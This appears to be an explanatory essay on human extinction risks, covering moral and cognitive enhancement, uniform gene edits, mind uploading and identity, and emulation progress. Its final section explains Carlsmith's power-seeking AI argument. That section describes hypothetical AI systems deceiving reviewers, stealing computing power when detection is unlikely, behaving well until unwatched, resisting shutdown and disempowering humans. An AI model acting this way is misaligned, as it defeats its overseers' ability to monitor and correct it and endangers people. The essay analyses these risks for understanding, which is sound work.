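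Annas and colleagues admit that the same techniques could save the species in extraordinary circumstances. If a catastrophe made everyone sterile, for example, cloning might be the only way to produce another generation. They foresee no such need.

### Could it be right to sacrifice us?

Posthumans might kill us even if they scrupulously followed their own morality. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, summarise the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument for this fear. People think it acceptable to feed carrots, which have no moral status, to rabbits, which can feel. Many also think it acceptable to experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for humans. In both cases, they sacrifice something of lower moral status for something of higher status. Agar infers that it would probably be permissible to sacrifice ordinary persons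 for "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours, and concludes that nobody should create post-persons.

Rakić and Ćirković reply that a being with higher moral status would also behave better, and would presumably feel a duty not to harm those who had made its existence possible. They add that humans already have inhibitions about wiping out lower species, so more moral beings should have stronger ones.

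I don't find this convincing. Kornienko notes that humans have caused several waves of mass extinction, so our inhibitions are poor evidence that anyone would be safe. The reply also makes good behaviour part of the definition of a post-person, so it gives no reason to expect such behaviour from a posthuman who is only cleverer than we are. Finally, Agar is arguing about what would be permissible, and if it were right to sacrifice ordinary people, the most conscientious post-persons might be the most willing to do it.

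A stronger reply is that no moral status is higher than a person's. On this view, humans have more protection than rabbits because humans can reason about what they ought to do. Any being that can do this has full moral status, and greater intelligence does not raise it. For example, surgeons may not take organs from an average patient to save a brilliant physicist. The weakness is that somebody has to decide where the threshold lies, and posthumans could set it at an ability that they have and we lack. We might be no more able to argue with them than laboratory monkeys are to argue with researchers.

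### More people able to kill everyone

Enhancement could also be dangerous long before anyone became posthuman. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people cleverer without improving their motives would raise the risk of catastrophe. They defend this view against the philosopher John Harris in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They think human moral psychology is adapted to small groups with simple tools, which could affect only their immediate surroundings. A few states gained the power to destroy the world in the mid-twentieth century, and Persson and Savulescu expect perhaps millions of people to gain it this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. Only a tiny fraction of them would want to use it, but in a group that large, that is still some people.

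Persson and Savulescu also argue that harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, while few will ever have the chance to save as many. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country, but someone who released a modified strain at the world's major airports could cause a global epidemic much faster. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stay up and can fall if one is removed.

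Harris objects that a good person could save the world as quickly as a bad one could destroy it, by killing the would-be destroyer. Persson and Savulescu reply that the rescue would last only until the next attempt, whereas the destruction would be permanent. They use the term "Ultimate Harm" for an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever.

A simple formula shows why the number of capable people matters so much. Suppose N people each have the means to destroy humanity, and each has an independent chance q of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them succeeds that year is

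1 − (1 − q)^N

The figures below use invented values for q (one in a million) and N. Nobody knows the true values.

| People with the means | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years | Risk in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% | Almost certain |

If "perhaps millions" of people gained the means to end humanity, each person's chance of succeeding, q, would have to be far below one in a million for humanity to last a century. The formula assumes that these people act independently and that nobody gets better at stopping them. It also treats q as the chance of success, which is much lower than the chance that someone tries.

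Enhancement would increase N if a lack of intelligence were the main thing stopping would-be destroyers, but they may also need materials, equipment and helpers. Persson and Savulescu themselves mention English settlers who used infected blankets to spread smallpox among Aboriginal Australians and Native Americans, which took hardly any medical knowledge. Intelligence would matter more for designing a new pathogen than for spreading an existing one.

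Cleverer people could also reduce q by building better defences. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, reports Harris's view that cognitive enhancement is our best prospect of defending ourselves against disaster. If enhancement gave ten times as many people the means to attack but made each attack a tenth as likely to succeed, the risk would hardly change. The dispute depends on whether enhancement would help attackers more than defenders, and neither side has measured that. Persson and Savulescu's point about the house of cards gives some reason to expect attackers to gain more, because a defence has to work every time.

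Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, reads Persson and Savulescu as wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement is perfect and compulsory. Persson and Savulescu deny this, saying they claimed only that faster science is worse in one respect. They want research into both kinds of enhancement to continue together, since moral enhancement may need discoveries that cognitive enhancement would speed up. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, raise the same difficulty, that delaying cognitive enhancement could also delay moral enhancement. I think this is the most awkward problem for Persson and Savulescu's 2008 argument, because the remedy it proposes may need more of the cognitive enhancement it treats as a cause of the danger.

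### The same mistake in everyone

If a genetic edit spread to everyone, a flaw in it could affect the whole species. Annas and colleagues observe that a gene seldom has only one function and usually interacts with others in complex ways, so a change that helps in one way may do harm in another.

Whether a genetic change is an improvement can depend on which viruses a person is exposed to. A well-known example is CCR5, the gene He Jiankui tried to disable in the twins whose genomes he edited. It codes for a protein on the surface of some immune cells, which the most common strains of HIV use to enter those cells. People who inherit two broken copies of the gene are highly resistant to those strains, but they are more likely to become seriously ill if they catch West Nile virus.

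If every parent chose this edit and a new virus killed only people without working CCR5, the virus might kill everybody, whereas a population with a mix of versions of the gene would lose only some of its members. Crop breeders know this problem well, because a disease that can kill one plant in a field of clones can usually kill the rest.

The harm could also appear late. If edited people had children at 25 and the fault became apparent only at 50, two generations would carry it before doctors noticed. Infertility would appear sooner, but by then clinics might have edited every child born in the previous 20 or 30 years.

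A faulty genetic edit could end the species only if almost everyone had it and it killed nearly all of them. Editing is unlikely to become that common, and if just one person in a thousand remained unedited, a world of 8 billion would still contain 8 million people without the fault. Parents would also want different edits, and doctors could try to repair a mistake once they found it. Universal editing is dangerous because everyone could share the same fault, but leaving many people unedited and avoiding a single standard genome would easily reduce that danger.

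### Moral enhancement as protection

Persson and Savulescu want to make people less likely to use the weapons that science has made possible. They propose moral bioenhancement, which uses drugs, genetic changes or other biological means to improve people's motives, especially altruism and a sense of justice. They argue that these traits have a biological basis, since identical twins resemble each other in both. They also cite evidence that women on average have more empathy than men and commit fewer murders, and suggest making men more like women in these respects.

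They think education alone is not enough, because people often know what is right and fail to do it. They suspect this is why morality has improved so little since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, while technology has changed most other parts of life.

Even if biology influences altruism, it may not be possible to raise altruism safely. A treatment that lowered murder rates might also fail to stop someone from destroying the world, because most murders have little in common with a carefully planned attack on humanity, and the plotter may even believe he is doing good. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, discusses the difference between a treatment that improves someone's morality and one that only makes him more motivated to be moral. The second could be disastrous if given to a fanatic who believed that killing everyone was his duty, since weakness of will might be all that was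 holding him back.

More altruism could also do harm if it extended only to one's own side. Persson and Savulescu quote the primatologist Frans de Waal on the evolutionary ties between morality and warfare, in which hostility to outsiders strengthened loyalty within the group. A useful treatment would have to extend people's concern to outsiders as well as strengthen it. Rakić and Ćirković add two further aims, a long-term perspective and respect for other people's liberty. Both seem sensible, though neither author has a technique for achieving them.

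Harris's best-known objection is that moral enhancement would destroy freedom. He argues that virtue requires the possibility of choosing badly, and that a person who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement would leave us free on either of two views of freedom. If we can be free even when our choices are fully determined, then a treatment that leads us to do what we think good takes no freedom away, and we would act as a very virtuous person acts now. If we are free because nothing fully determines what we do, then no treatment could fully determine it either, and our freedom would limit how well the treatment worked.

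This is a good reply to the objection that a mild treatment would turn people into robots, but it does less to answer the worry about who controls the treatment. Persson and Savulescu have also imagined a "God machine" that removes a person's wish to do something immoral as soon as it arises. Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, argues that people would be unfree under such a machine even if it never intervened, because somebody else would hold power over them. He thinks any technology that shapes behaviour biologically is much more likely to serve bad ends than good ones.

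Rakić and Ćirković also worry that preventing extinction by surveillance and force could lead to a totalitarian state, and that new technology could make such a state more stable than past ones. Its rulers might watch private life everywhere and use brain surgery on opponents. Rakić and Ćirković therefore favour voluntary enhancement as a way to avoid both extinction and tyranny. A permanent global tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe, so this objection concerns survival in the wider sense as well as liberty.

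### Who would take it?

Persson and Savulescu pointed out in 2008 that the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to volunteer for it. They concluded that it should be compulsory once it was safe, like education or fluoride in water. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, notes that they have since moved away from compulsion, and asks whether a voluntary programme could work.

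Gibson answers with a comparison to vaccination. An infection dies out when each case leads on average to fewer than one new case, so a vaccine can protect people who never received it. Bad behaviour may spread in a similar way. Gibson cites research on organisations in which rudeness spread from person to person, reaching people who had never met the original offender. If enough people took the treatment, wrongdoing would spread less, and untreated people would pick up better habits from those around them.

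In the simplest models of infection, the share of people who need protection is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune. If each wrong led to two more, half the population would need a fully effective treatment, or nine in ten if each led to ten more. Gibson gives no figure for morality and accepts that the threshold may be impossible to find, or so high that reaching it would require compulsion.

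Herd immunity would be poor protection against a lone attacker, because the few who refuse treatment may be the dangerous ones. In the earlier example, 100,000 people have the means to destroy humanity and the annual risk is 9.5 per cent. The risk would be the same if 100 of them accounted for nearly all the danger, each with a one in a thousand chance of destroying humanity in a given year. If the other 99,900 volunteered for treatment and the 100 refused, 99.9 per cent of the group would be treated, but the risk would still be about 9.5 per cent. It would fall only if the treated majority also influenced the 100 or caught them in time. Gibson concedes that police and counterterrorism agencies would still have to deal with such people.

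Compulsion would not be reliable either. Governments already struggle to maintain vaccination rates, and someone who can hide a laboratory could probably also avoid a compulsory pill. The programme could also fail because of its designers. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014) argues that if people are as morally defective as Persson and Savulescu believe, the people who write its rules will be defective too. Flawed people do sometimes build good institutions, so the programme would not necessarily fail, but the argument is a strong reason not to give one institution control over everybody's motives.

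Persson and Savulescu admit that finding and applying techniques for moral enhancement will take time, "quite possibly too much time". Heritable changes would be slower than drugs, because even if every baby born from tomorrow were more altruistic, people born earlier would still fill most positions of power for another 40 or 50 years. Moral enhancement might one day reduce the risk from ordinary hatred and negligence, but it offers very little protection in the next few decades.

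### Is a human-only future more dangerous?

The philosopher Mark Walker, quoted in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, grants that creating posthumans may be a very dangerous experiment. He thinks not trying is even more dangerous, because technology has made it highly probable that a human-only future will end in extinction. He hopes that posthumans will be more virtuous as well as more intelligent. The article objects that, on this view, the only way to save humanity is to get rid of it ourselves.

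The retort is fair only if "humanity" is meant in the narrow sense and posthumans replace us rather than live alongside us. But even people who care only about intelligent life in general need to know how large the risks are, and how soon posthumans would reduce them.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose ordinary humans face a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction every year. Over a thousand years, their chance of dying out is about 63 per cent. Now suppose it takes a century to create posthumans, who then face a tenth of the annual risk. If the change itself carried no risk, the chance of extinction over the same thousand years would fall to about 17 per cent. The change could carry a one-off extinction risk of up to about 56 per cent and the total risk would still be lower than if humans had stayed as they were.

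Over 200 years instead of a thousand, the change is worthwhile only if it carries a risk of no more than about 9 per cent. Over the first hundred years, any risk at all makes matters worse, because the safer posthumans have not yet arrived. If posthumans turned out no safer than we are, the change would never be worth any risk, so Walker's case depends heavily on the assumption that they would be safer. Smarter beings might manage dangerous technology better, but they would also invent more of it, which is what Persson and Savulescu fear.

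### Raising intelligence in time to manage AI

Some people who are alarmed by AI want enhancement because they doubt that today's researchers can make a superintelligence safe, and they want to raise people clever enough to do it. Not everyone would need to be enhanced, since a few thousand exceptional researchers might be enough. This approach also avoids most of the dispute over freedom, because it doesn't require altering anyone's motives.

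The difficulty with this plan is how long it would take. Children from embryos selected in 2026 will not turn 25 until 2051, and the gains from selection are much too small. Editing might do far more, but if it is about 30 years away, as Visscher and colleagues guess, the first edited children will start their careers around 2080. Scientists would also have to find many of the variants that affect intelligence. Drugs or brain implants for adults would avoid the wait for a new generation, but none now available produces a large enough gain.

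Enhanced researchers also might not choose to work on safety. Companies trying to build more powerful AI would value their talent too, and a small group of them could speed up that work as easily as make it safer. The proposal is much more plausible if governments first slow AI development for several decades. If they cannot, more powerful AI may be built before the enhanced children are old enough to help control it.

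## Would anyone survive if people became machines?

Gene editing would need decades to produce a cleverer adult. Uploading might be faster, because an adult's mind could run at high speed as soon as it became a computer program. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct if everybody uploaded, but philosophers are closely divided on whether the people themselves would have survived.

### From brain to program

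Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes the usual proposal for uploading a mind. Technicians would freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan each slice at high resolution. Software would assemble the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons, the connections between them and their strength. A powerful computer would then simulate the brain from this map, using models of how each part behaves.

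A map of the brain's wiring would probably not be enough to emulate a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain that researchers cannot tell from the connections how often neurons fire or how their synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) behave. Researchers would therefore also want recordings of the brain's activity made while the person was alive.

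Zanichelli and colleagues also separate emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, whereas an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes. A chatbot trained on a dead relative's diary would be a simulation, not an upload, even if it imitated them convincingly. If someone asked it about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent something, while an emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't.

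The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes several kinds of uploading in *Mind Uploading*, an extract from a 2010 paper. He calls the freeze-and-slice method destructive because the original brain does not survive it. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner that could record every neuron and synapse from outside the head, and he saw no such technology on the horizon. In gradual uploading, tiny robots enter the brain and each attaches itself to one neuron. The robot learns to imitate the neuron, replaces it and moves on to another, until no living neurons remain.

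### An extinction with everyone's consent

People would have strong reasons to volunteer for destructive uploading. Uploads would not age and could keep backups. Chalmers expects that anyone who wants to match the speed of machines will probably have to give up their biological brain entirely. If everyone on Earth accepted the procedure for such reasons, expecting to survive it, *Homo sapiens* would end when the last person was uploaded.

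Uploading would end the species only if people did it before having children. If they uploaded only in old age, after raising children, births would continue and the species would live on beside a growing population of uploads. Suppose instead that nine in ten people in every generation uploaded before having children, and the rest had just enough children to replace themselves. A population of 8 billion would fall below one person after ten generations, or about 250 years. If only half uploaded early, it would take 33 generations, or about 800 years. As with gene editing, a community that refused to upload could keep the species going much longer.

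Whether this would be a tragedy depends on two questions that people often run together.

| | The upload is the same person | The upload is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **The upload is conscious** | The species ends, but nobody dies | Everyone dies, and conscious copies take their place |
| **The upload is not conscious** | At best, people persist without experiencing anything | Everyone dies, and nothing that replaces them feels anything |

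The bottom row is normative extinction because the successors lack consciousness. In the stranger top-right case, about 8 billion people would have died, as in an asteroid impact, but the world would still be full of people who remembered the lives of the dead and thought they were the same people.

The uploads would behave the same way in all four cases. The first volunteers' uploads would tell their families that the procedure had worked, even if it had killed the volunteers. Doctors usually learn from patients who get worse or die, but a fatal error in uploading could go unnoticed until everyone had been uploaded.

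A person could also accept the risk rationally. Suppose a woman of 30 expects another 50 years of biological life, or 1,000 years as an upload. If she wants only to maximise her expected years of life, destructive uploading is worth the risk as long as she thinks it has more than a 5 per cent chance of preserving her. But if everyone made the same choice, uploading would preserve either all of them or none. A 90 per cent chance of success would therefore mean a 10 per cent chance that everyone died, rather than the death of one person in ten.

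### Would an upload feel anything?

There is no accepted theory of which systems are conscious. Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the system is made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, and argues for it by asking what would happen during gradual uploading.

Chalmers argues that a man would most probably stay conscious if surgeons replaced his neurons one at a time with chips that responded to every input exactly as the neurons did. The man's behaviour would never change. If the finished silicon brain were unconscious, his experience must have vanished either suddenly or gradually. Chalmers finds a sudden loss extremely unlikely, because replacing one neuron, or part of one, would have ended all of the man's experience. If the loss was gradual, there was a stage at which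 the man might have seen only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible because it would require a conscious person to be deeply out of touch with his own experience.

A familiar objection is that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers replies that some properties do survive simulation, since a simulated computer is still a computer. He thinks consciousness is one of them because it depends on organisation.

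A harder objection is that the man's reports are not evidence. The thought experiment stipulates that the chips preserve his behaviour, so he would say that nothing had changed even if everything had. The argument then depends on judging it implausible that his words and experience would differ so much, but people formed their sense of what is plausible without ever meeting anyone with a half-silicon brain. Chalmers predicts that friends and relatives with partial uploads would convince nearly everyone. They probably would, but they would be just as convincing if uploading did not preserve consciousness.

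The argument also applies only to perfect duplicates. It gives no assurance that anyone would survive if computers cannot reproduce some part of what neurons do, or if engineers leave out chemistry that matters.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), prefers to wait for evidence. She suggests a "chip test", in which surgeons replace a part of the brain involved in consciousness with a chip and ask the patient whether any experience has gone. A reported loss would be strong evidence against that kind of chip, but a report of no loss would be much weaker evidence in its favour, for the reason just given.

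### Would it be the same person?

Most of this debate depends on a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who did not write about uploading. A teletransporter scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars out of new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the machine. In a second version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days while his replica lives on.

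Parfit also considers a person whose two brain hemispheres go into separate bodies, and each wakes up with the person's memories and character. The two survivors are different people, so they cannot both be identical to the original. Yet it seems odd to call this death, because the original would have counted as surviving if only one of them had woken up. Parfit concludes that what matters is whether someone in the future has the right psychological connections to us, such as memories and intentions, rather than whether that person is identical to us. More than one person can have these connections. On this view, the dying traveller's relation to his replica is about as good as ordinary survival.

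The dying traveller may well disagree, because he will not see Mars even if his replica does. Chalmers similarly says that a perfect twin's survival might be some consolation to him but would be much worse than surviving himself. Parfit can answer that this reaction rests on a false belief about what a self is, but almost everyone has the reaction, and it is unclear why a theory should outweigh it.

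Chalmers turns the two cases into opposing arguments. In the first, a clinic uploads Dave without harming him, leaving the biological BioDave and the uploaded DigiDave. BioDave, who keeps the house and the friends, seems to be the real Dave, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. If DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn the copy into Dave, so destructive uploading kills him. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best answer is Parfit's view that Dave survives as both, as the split-brain patient does, which would give both an equal claim to his house.

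In the second argument, 1 per cent of Dave's brain is replaced each month for 100 months. No single step seems to kill him, so he is still Dave at the end. The process is then sped up to take hours, then minutes, then seconds. If he survives each of these, it is hard to see why he would not survive having his whole brain replaced at once. The pessimist's best answer is that survival depends on the intermediate stages. A ship may remain the same ship if its planks are replaced one by one, but a new ship built from the same plans does not become the old one.

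The two arguments cannot both be sound, and Chalmers does not claim to know which one fails. He would hesitate before destructive uploading, but is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a teletransported person survives, and 31 per cent thought that the person dies. Of those who held a psychological theory of identity, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of those who held a biological one.

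Schneider is more pessimistic than Chalmers. She argues against the view, popular among transhumanists, that a person is a pattern of information. A computer could run the same pattern a thousand times, and a thousand separate minds cannot all be one person. She adds that people, like other concrete objects, follow a continuous path through space. But in uploading, information travels to the computer while the brain stays where it was.

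This is a strong objection to scanning but a weaker one to gradual replacement inside the skull, where nothing jumps from one place to another. Schneider is pessimistic about gradual uploading too, because she thinks the same problems arise piece by piece. She then has to explain why replacing neurons with chips ends a person when the body's ordinary replacement of its matter does not.

Another response is to accept the loss and ask how bad it is. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker distinguishes tokens from types. A single copy of a novel is a token and the novel itself is the type, so burning one copy does not destroy the novel. Walker concedes that uploading loses the token, but argues that it keeps the type and that this may be worth the loss. This argument is more persuasive for someone who is already dying than for a healthy 30-year-old.

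### Who are "we"?

The same disagreement affects the warning that AI may kill us all. Sauchelli points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that writers on the subject seldom say what kind of thing "we" are. Animalists hold that each of us is a living organism, while on the psychological approach each of us is a mind or self, which the organism supports.

An animalist would say that no upload or ordinary AI could be one of us, so we would be extinct even if everyone had uploaded successfully. A psychological theorist who is also a functionalist would say that we still existed. Sauchelli concludes that transhumanists who expect to survive as uploads cannot consistently define humanity as *Homo sapiens* and its biological descendants.

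He also concludes that if our survival depends on continuity of memory, an event that wiped everyone's memory would threaten it even if every body stayed healthy. And if we are minds, a conscious AI with the right mental life might count as one of us, "perhaps as our exceptionally gifted brethren".

That last step needs more support. An AI might be the same kind of thing as a human mind without continuing any particular person's life. If it killed everyone, no existing person would survive, even if the AI counted as one of us. Sauchelli accepts that a violent takeover could still be a catastrophe. He also doubts that current AI systems belong to "us", because he is not convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that makes us what we are.

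### When minds can make copies

Bostrom's 2004 paper argues that things could go badly even if uploading works perfectly and the first uploads are conscious and the same people as before. It gives two detailed scenarios for the slow kind of disaster he calls a whimper.

In Bostrom's first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better module. Later it rents modules for language and for managing its life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. Eventually the economy contains immensely clever systems, but none that is conscious. He considers this world worthless because nobody is there to enjoy it, not because silicon has replaced neurons.

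In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but have no time for friendship, music, games or love. Bostrom imagines them doing endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

The speed at which uploads could be copied makes both scenarios more plausible. People today have far fewer children than they could support, but Bostrom thinks an upload population might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single upload would become more than 8 billion in 33 days. No economy could grow that fast for long, so income per head would fall until it barely paid for the computer time each upload needed to run.

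Selection would also speed up. Suppose minds that never rest leave 1 per cent more copies per generation than minds that take time off, and the two groups start equal in number. The first group would outnumber the second by a thousand to one after about 694 generations. That would take more than 17,000 years for humans, with 25-year generations, but less than two years for uploads that copied themselves daily.

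Leisure might still have advantages, since rest and play may make minds more inventive. Bostrom also considers whether art and humour might survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail. He is sceptical, because uploads would not need to attract mates and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. He admits that a mind's parts may work well only with each other, which would prevent the first scenario, but he sees no good reason to be confident that this is so. Chalmers's argument about consciousness gives little reassurance here, because it applies to faithful copies of a brain, which the outsourcers would no longer be.

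As a remedy, Bostrom's 2004 paper repeats his 2002 suggestion of a tax on the most ruthlessly efficient minds, enforced by a singleton so that no rival society could gain by refusing. It also proposes subsidies for minds that keep the capacities we value. Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect them, partly because each person would leave it to others to pay. He adds that the singleton could even be a shared moral code that enforced itself.

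Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might also become a permanent tyranny, and that the valued minds might not lose without one. They could join alliances, and a mind whose motives others could inspect might be able to make unbreakable promises. Such an alliance might protect its weaker members indefinitely, although it would then be a kind of singleton itself. Bostrom warns against assuming that evolution will keep producing things worth having, but he does not claim that either scenario will happen.

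The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar world much less darkly in his book *The Age of Em* (2016) ("em" is short for emulation). He also expects fierce competition, wages near subsistence and long working hours, with most ems copied from a small number of very productive people. Ordinary humans, unable to compete for jobs, live on their investments. But his ems still fall in love, make jokes and have friends, and he thinks many of them would find their lives worthwhile.

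Hanson and Bostrom differ mainly about how easily engineers could separate a mind into parts. Hanson assumes that they will be able to copy brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them, so ems stay recognisably human. If he is right, the outsourcers would appear only later. But his book covers only the first period after emulation arrives, and research by very fast ems could make that period short.

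### How far brain emulation had come by 2026

Complete wiring maps, called connectomes, exist only for very small animals. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The work took about four years and identified more than 300 million connections, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. The neuron counts below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except the roundworm's, which is well known.

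| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped | How many times more neurons a human brain has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system, about ten times | 285 million |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Scans of the whole brain; checking was unfinished in 2025 | 860,000 |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000, including the nerve cord | The whole central nervous system | 520,000 |
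| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | 1,200 |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | 1 |

Even the human fragment is far from finished. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of them.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than these figures suggest. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex on a Japanese supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. An upload would have to copy a particular person, whereas this simulation draws on general databases of cells and connections and does not copy any particular mouse.

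Recording neurons' activity is harder. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Light scatters in brain tissue, so light-based methods cannot record single cells in the deeper parts of a mouse's brain. For large brains, researchers would have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

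Some researchers still expect success within a lifetime. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away", and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a similar forecast. Both draw on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so their estimates are not independent. By that report's estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

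The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. The original roundworm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. According to the Asimov Press essay, new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At that price, mapping one human brain would cost more than $120 billion.

Extinction by consent would therefore require the price of scanning to fall much further, because each of the 8 billion people would need a separate scan. Mapping a human brain for $10,000 would mean cutting even the hoped-for mouse price by a factor of about 12 million. Bostrom's scenarios could begin with a single successful upload, which could then copy itself to supply the rest of the population.

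## How could artificial intelligence kill every human being?

Companies already build AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some researchers fear that a far more capable agent will one day pursue a goal its makers never intended, and will kill people because they stand in its way. The agent would not have to hate anyone or be conscious. Its "goal" is only the result that its actions steadily work towards, just as a chess program's goal is to win.

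### Why a machine might seek power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument step by step. It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they accurately model what they could gain from power over people.

Developers do not write the goals of such a system. They use machine learning to search automatically through a vast number of possible systems for one whose behaviour scores well, and they cannot simply inspect the result to find its goals. If they reward an AI for answers that human reviewers like, it may learn to solve problems or to please reviewers. Both goals produce the same behaviour until the AI meets a problem on which a false answer would please the reviewers more.

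Power is useful for almost any goal. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed this idea, now called instrumental convergence. An AI that looks for a cancer cure, one that trades shares and one that makes paperclips would all get further with more money and computers, and all would fail if someone switched them off. Each therefore has a reason to protect itself, even if it doesn't fear death.

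That reason is sometimes too weak to change what an AI does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 60 per cent chance of finishing its task honestly. Stealing computing power would raise this to 90 per cent if nobody noticed, but its operators would switch it off if they did. With a 50 per cent risk of detection, theft gives the agent only a 45 per cent chance of success, so it does better by obeying. If the risk falls to 20 per cent, theft becomes the better choice, with a 72 per cent chance of success. An AI with an unwanted goal could therefore behave perfectly for years, then misbehave once it became better at hiding its actions or people stopped watching.

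*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a precondition for this kind of danger. A system with situational awareness knows it is an AI and can tell whether it is in training or in use. Such a system might pass every safety test and still be dangerous.

Writers on AI often compare our position with that of chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on a cleverer species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled them. People can also shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

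### Six premises and a number

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
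| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He asks readers not to rely on the exact figures, because low and high guesses for the premises give anything from about 1 to 40 per cent. People also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower estimate. He tried a version with only three premises and still got about 5 per cent, but this is weak confirmation because he deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent.

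AI has also advanced a great deal since 2021. Someone who now treated the first two premises as certain would get almost 10 per cent by multiplying his other four probabilities.

The fifth premise leaves the most room for people to save themselves. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far short of people losing control of the world. Carlsmith finds it plausible that smaller failures would come first, such as AI systems that steal money, and that these would lead to product recalls, new laws or even global bans. Nuclear accidents helped shrink nuclear power in several countries, and people have largely avoided cloning humans. Correction could still fail if AI improved too fast for anyone to learn from the accidents. It could also fail if safe systems cost more or did less than risky ones, because careful companies would then lose business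 to careless ones.

His final figure is an estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, which can leave everyone alive, rather than of extinction. If machines took permanent control and kept 8 billion people fed and entertained, all six premises could be true without anyone dying. The risk of extinction therefore also depends on what the machines would do with the people they had defeated.

### From losing control to losing everyone

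One reason an AI might kill people is to stop them from fighting back. They could try to switch it off or build a second AI with different goals. Carlsmith points out that an AI would have some advantages in a war. It could keep copies of itself in many places, disease would not affect it, and it might have no home territory to threaten in return. People would also have advantages, because they built the world's roads, factories and power stations for their own use.

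People could also die because the machines needed the same land and energy as they did. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose a machine economy started at humanity's current power use and increased it by 10 per cent a year, using nuclear reactors or other sources that add heat to the planet. After 67 years its waste heat would equal a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which would warm the planet by about 6°C before any knock-on effects. After 91 years it would equal all of that sunlight and warm the planet by almost 50°C. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat but would take up land that farms could use.

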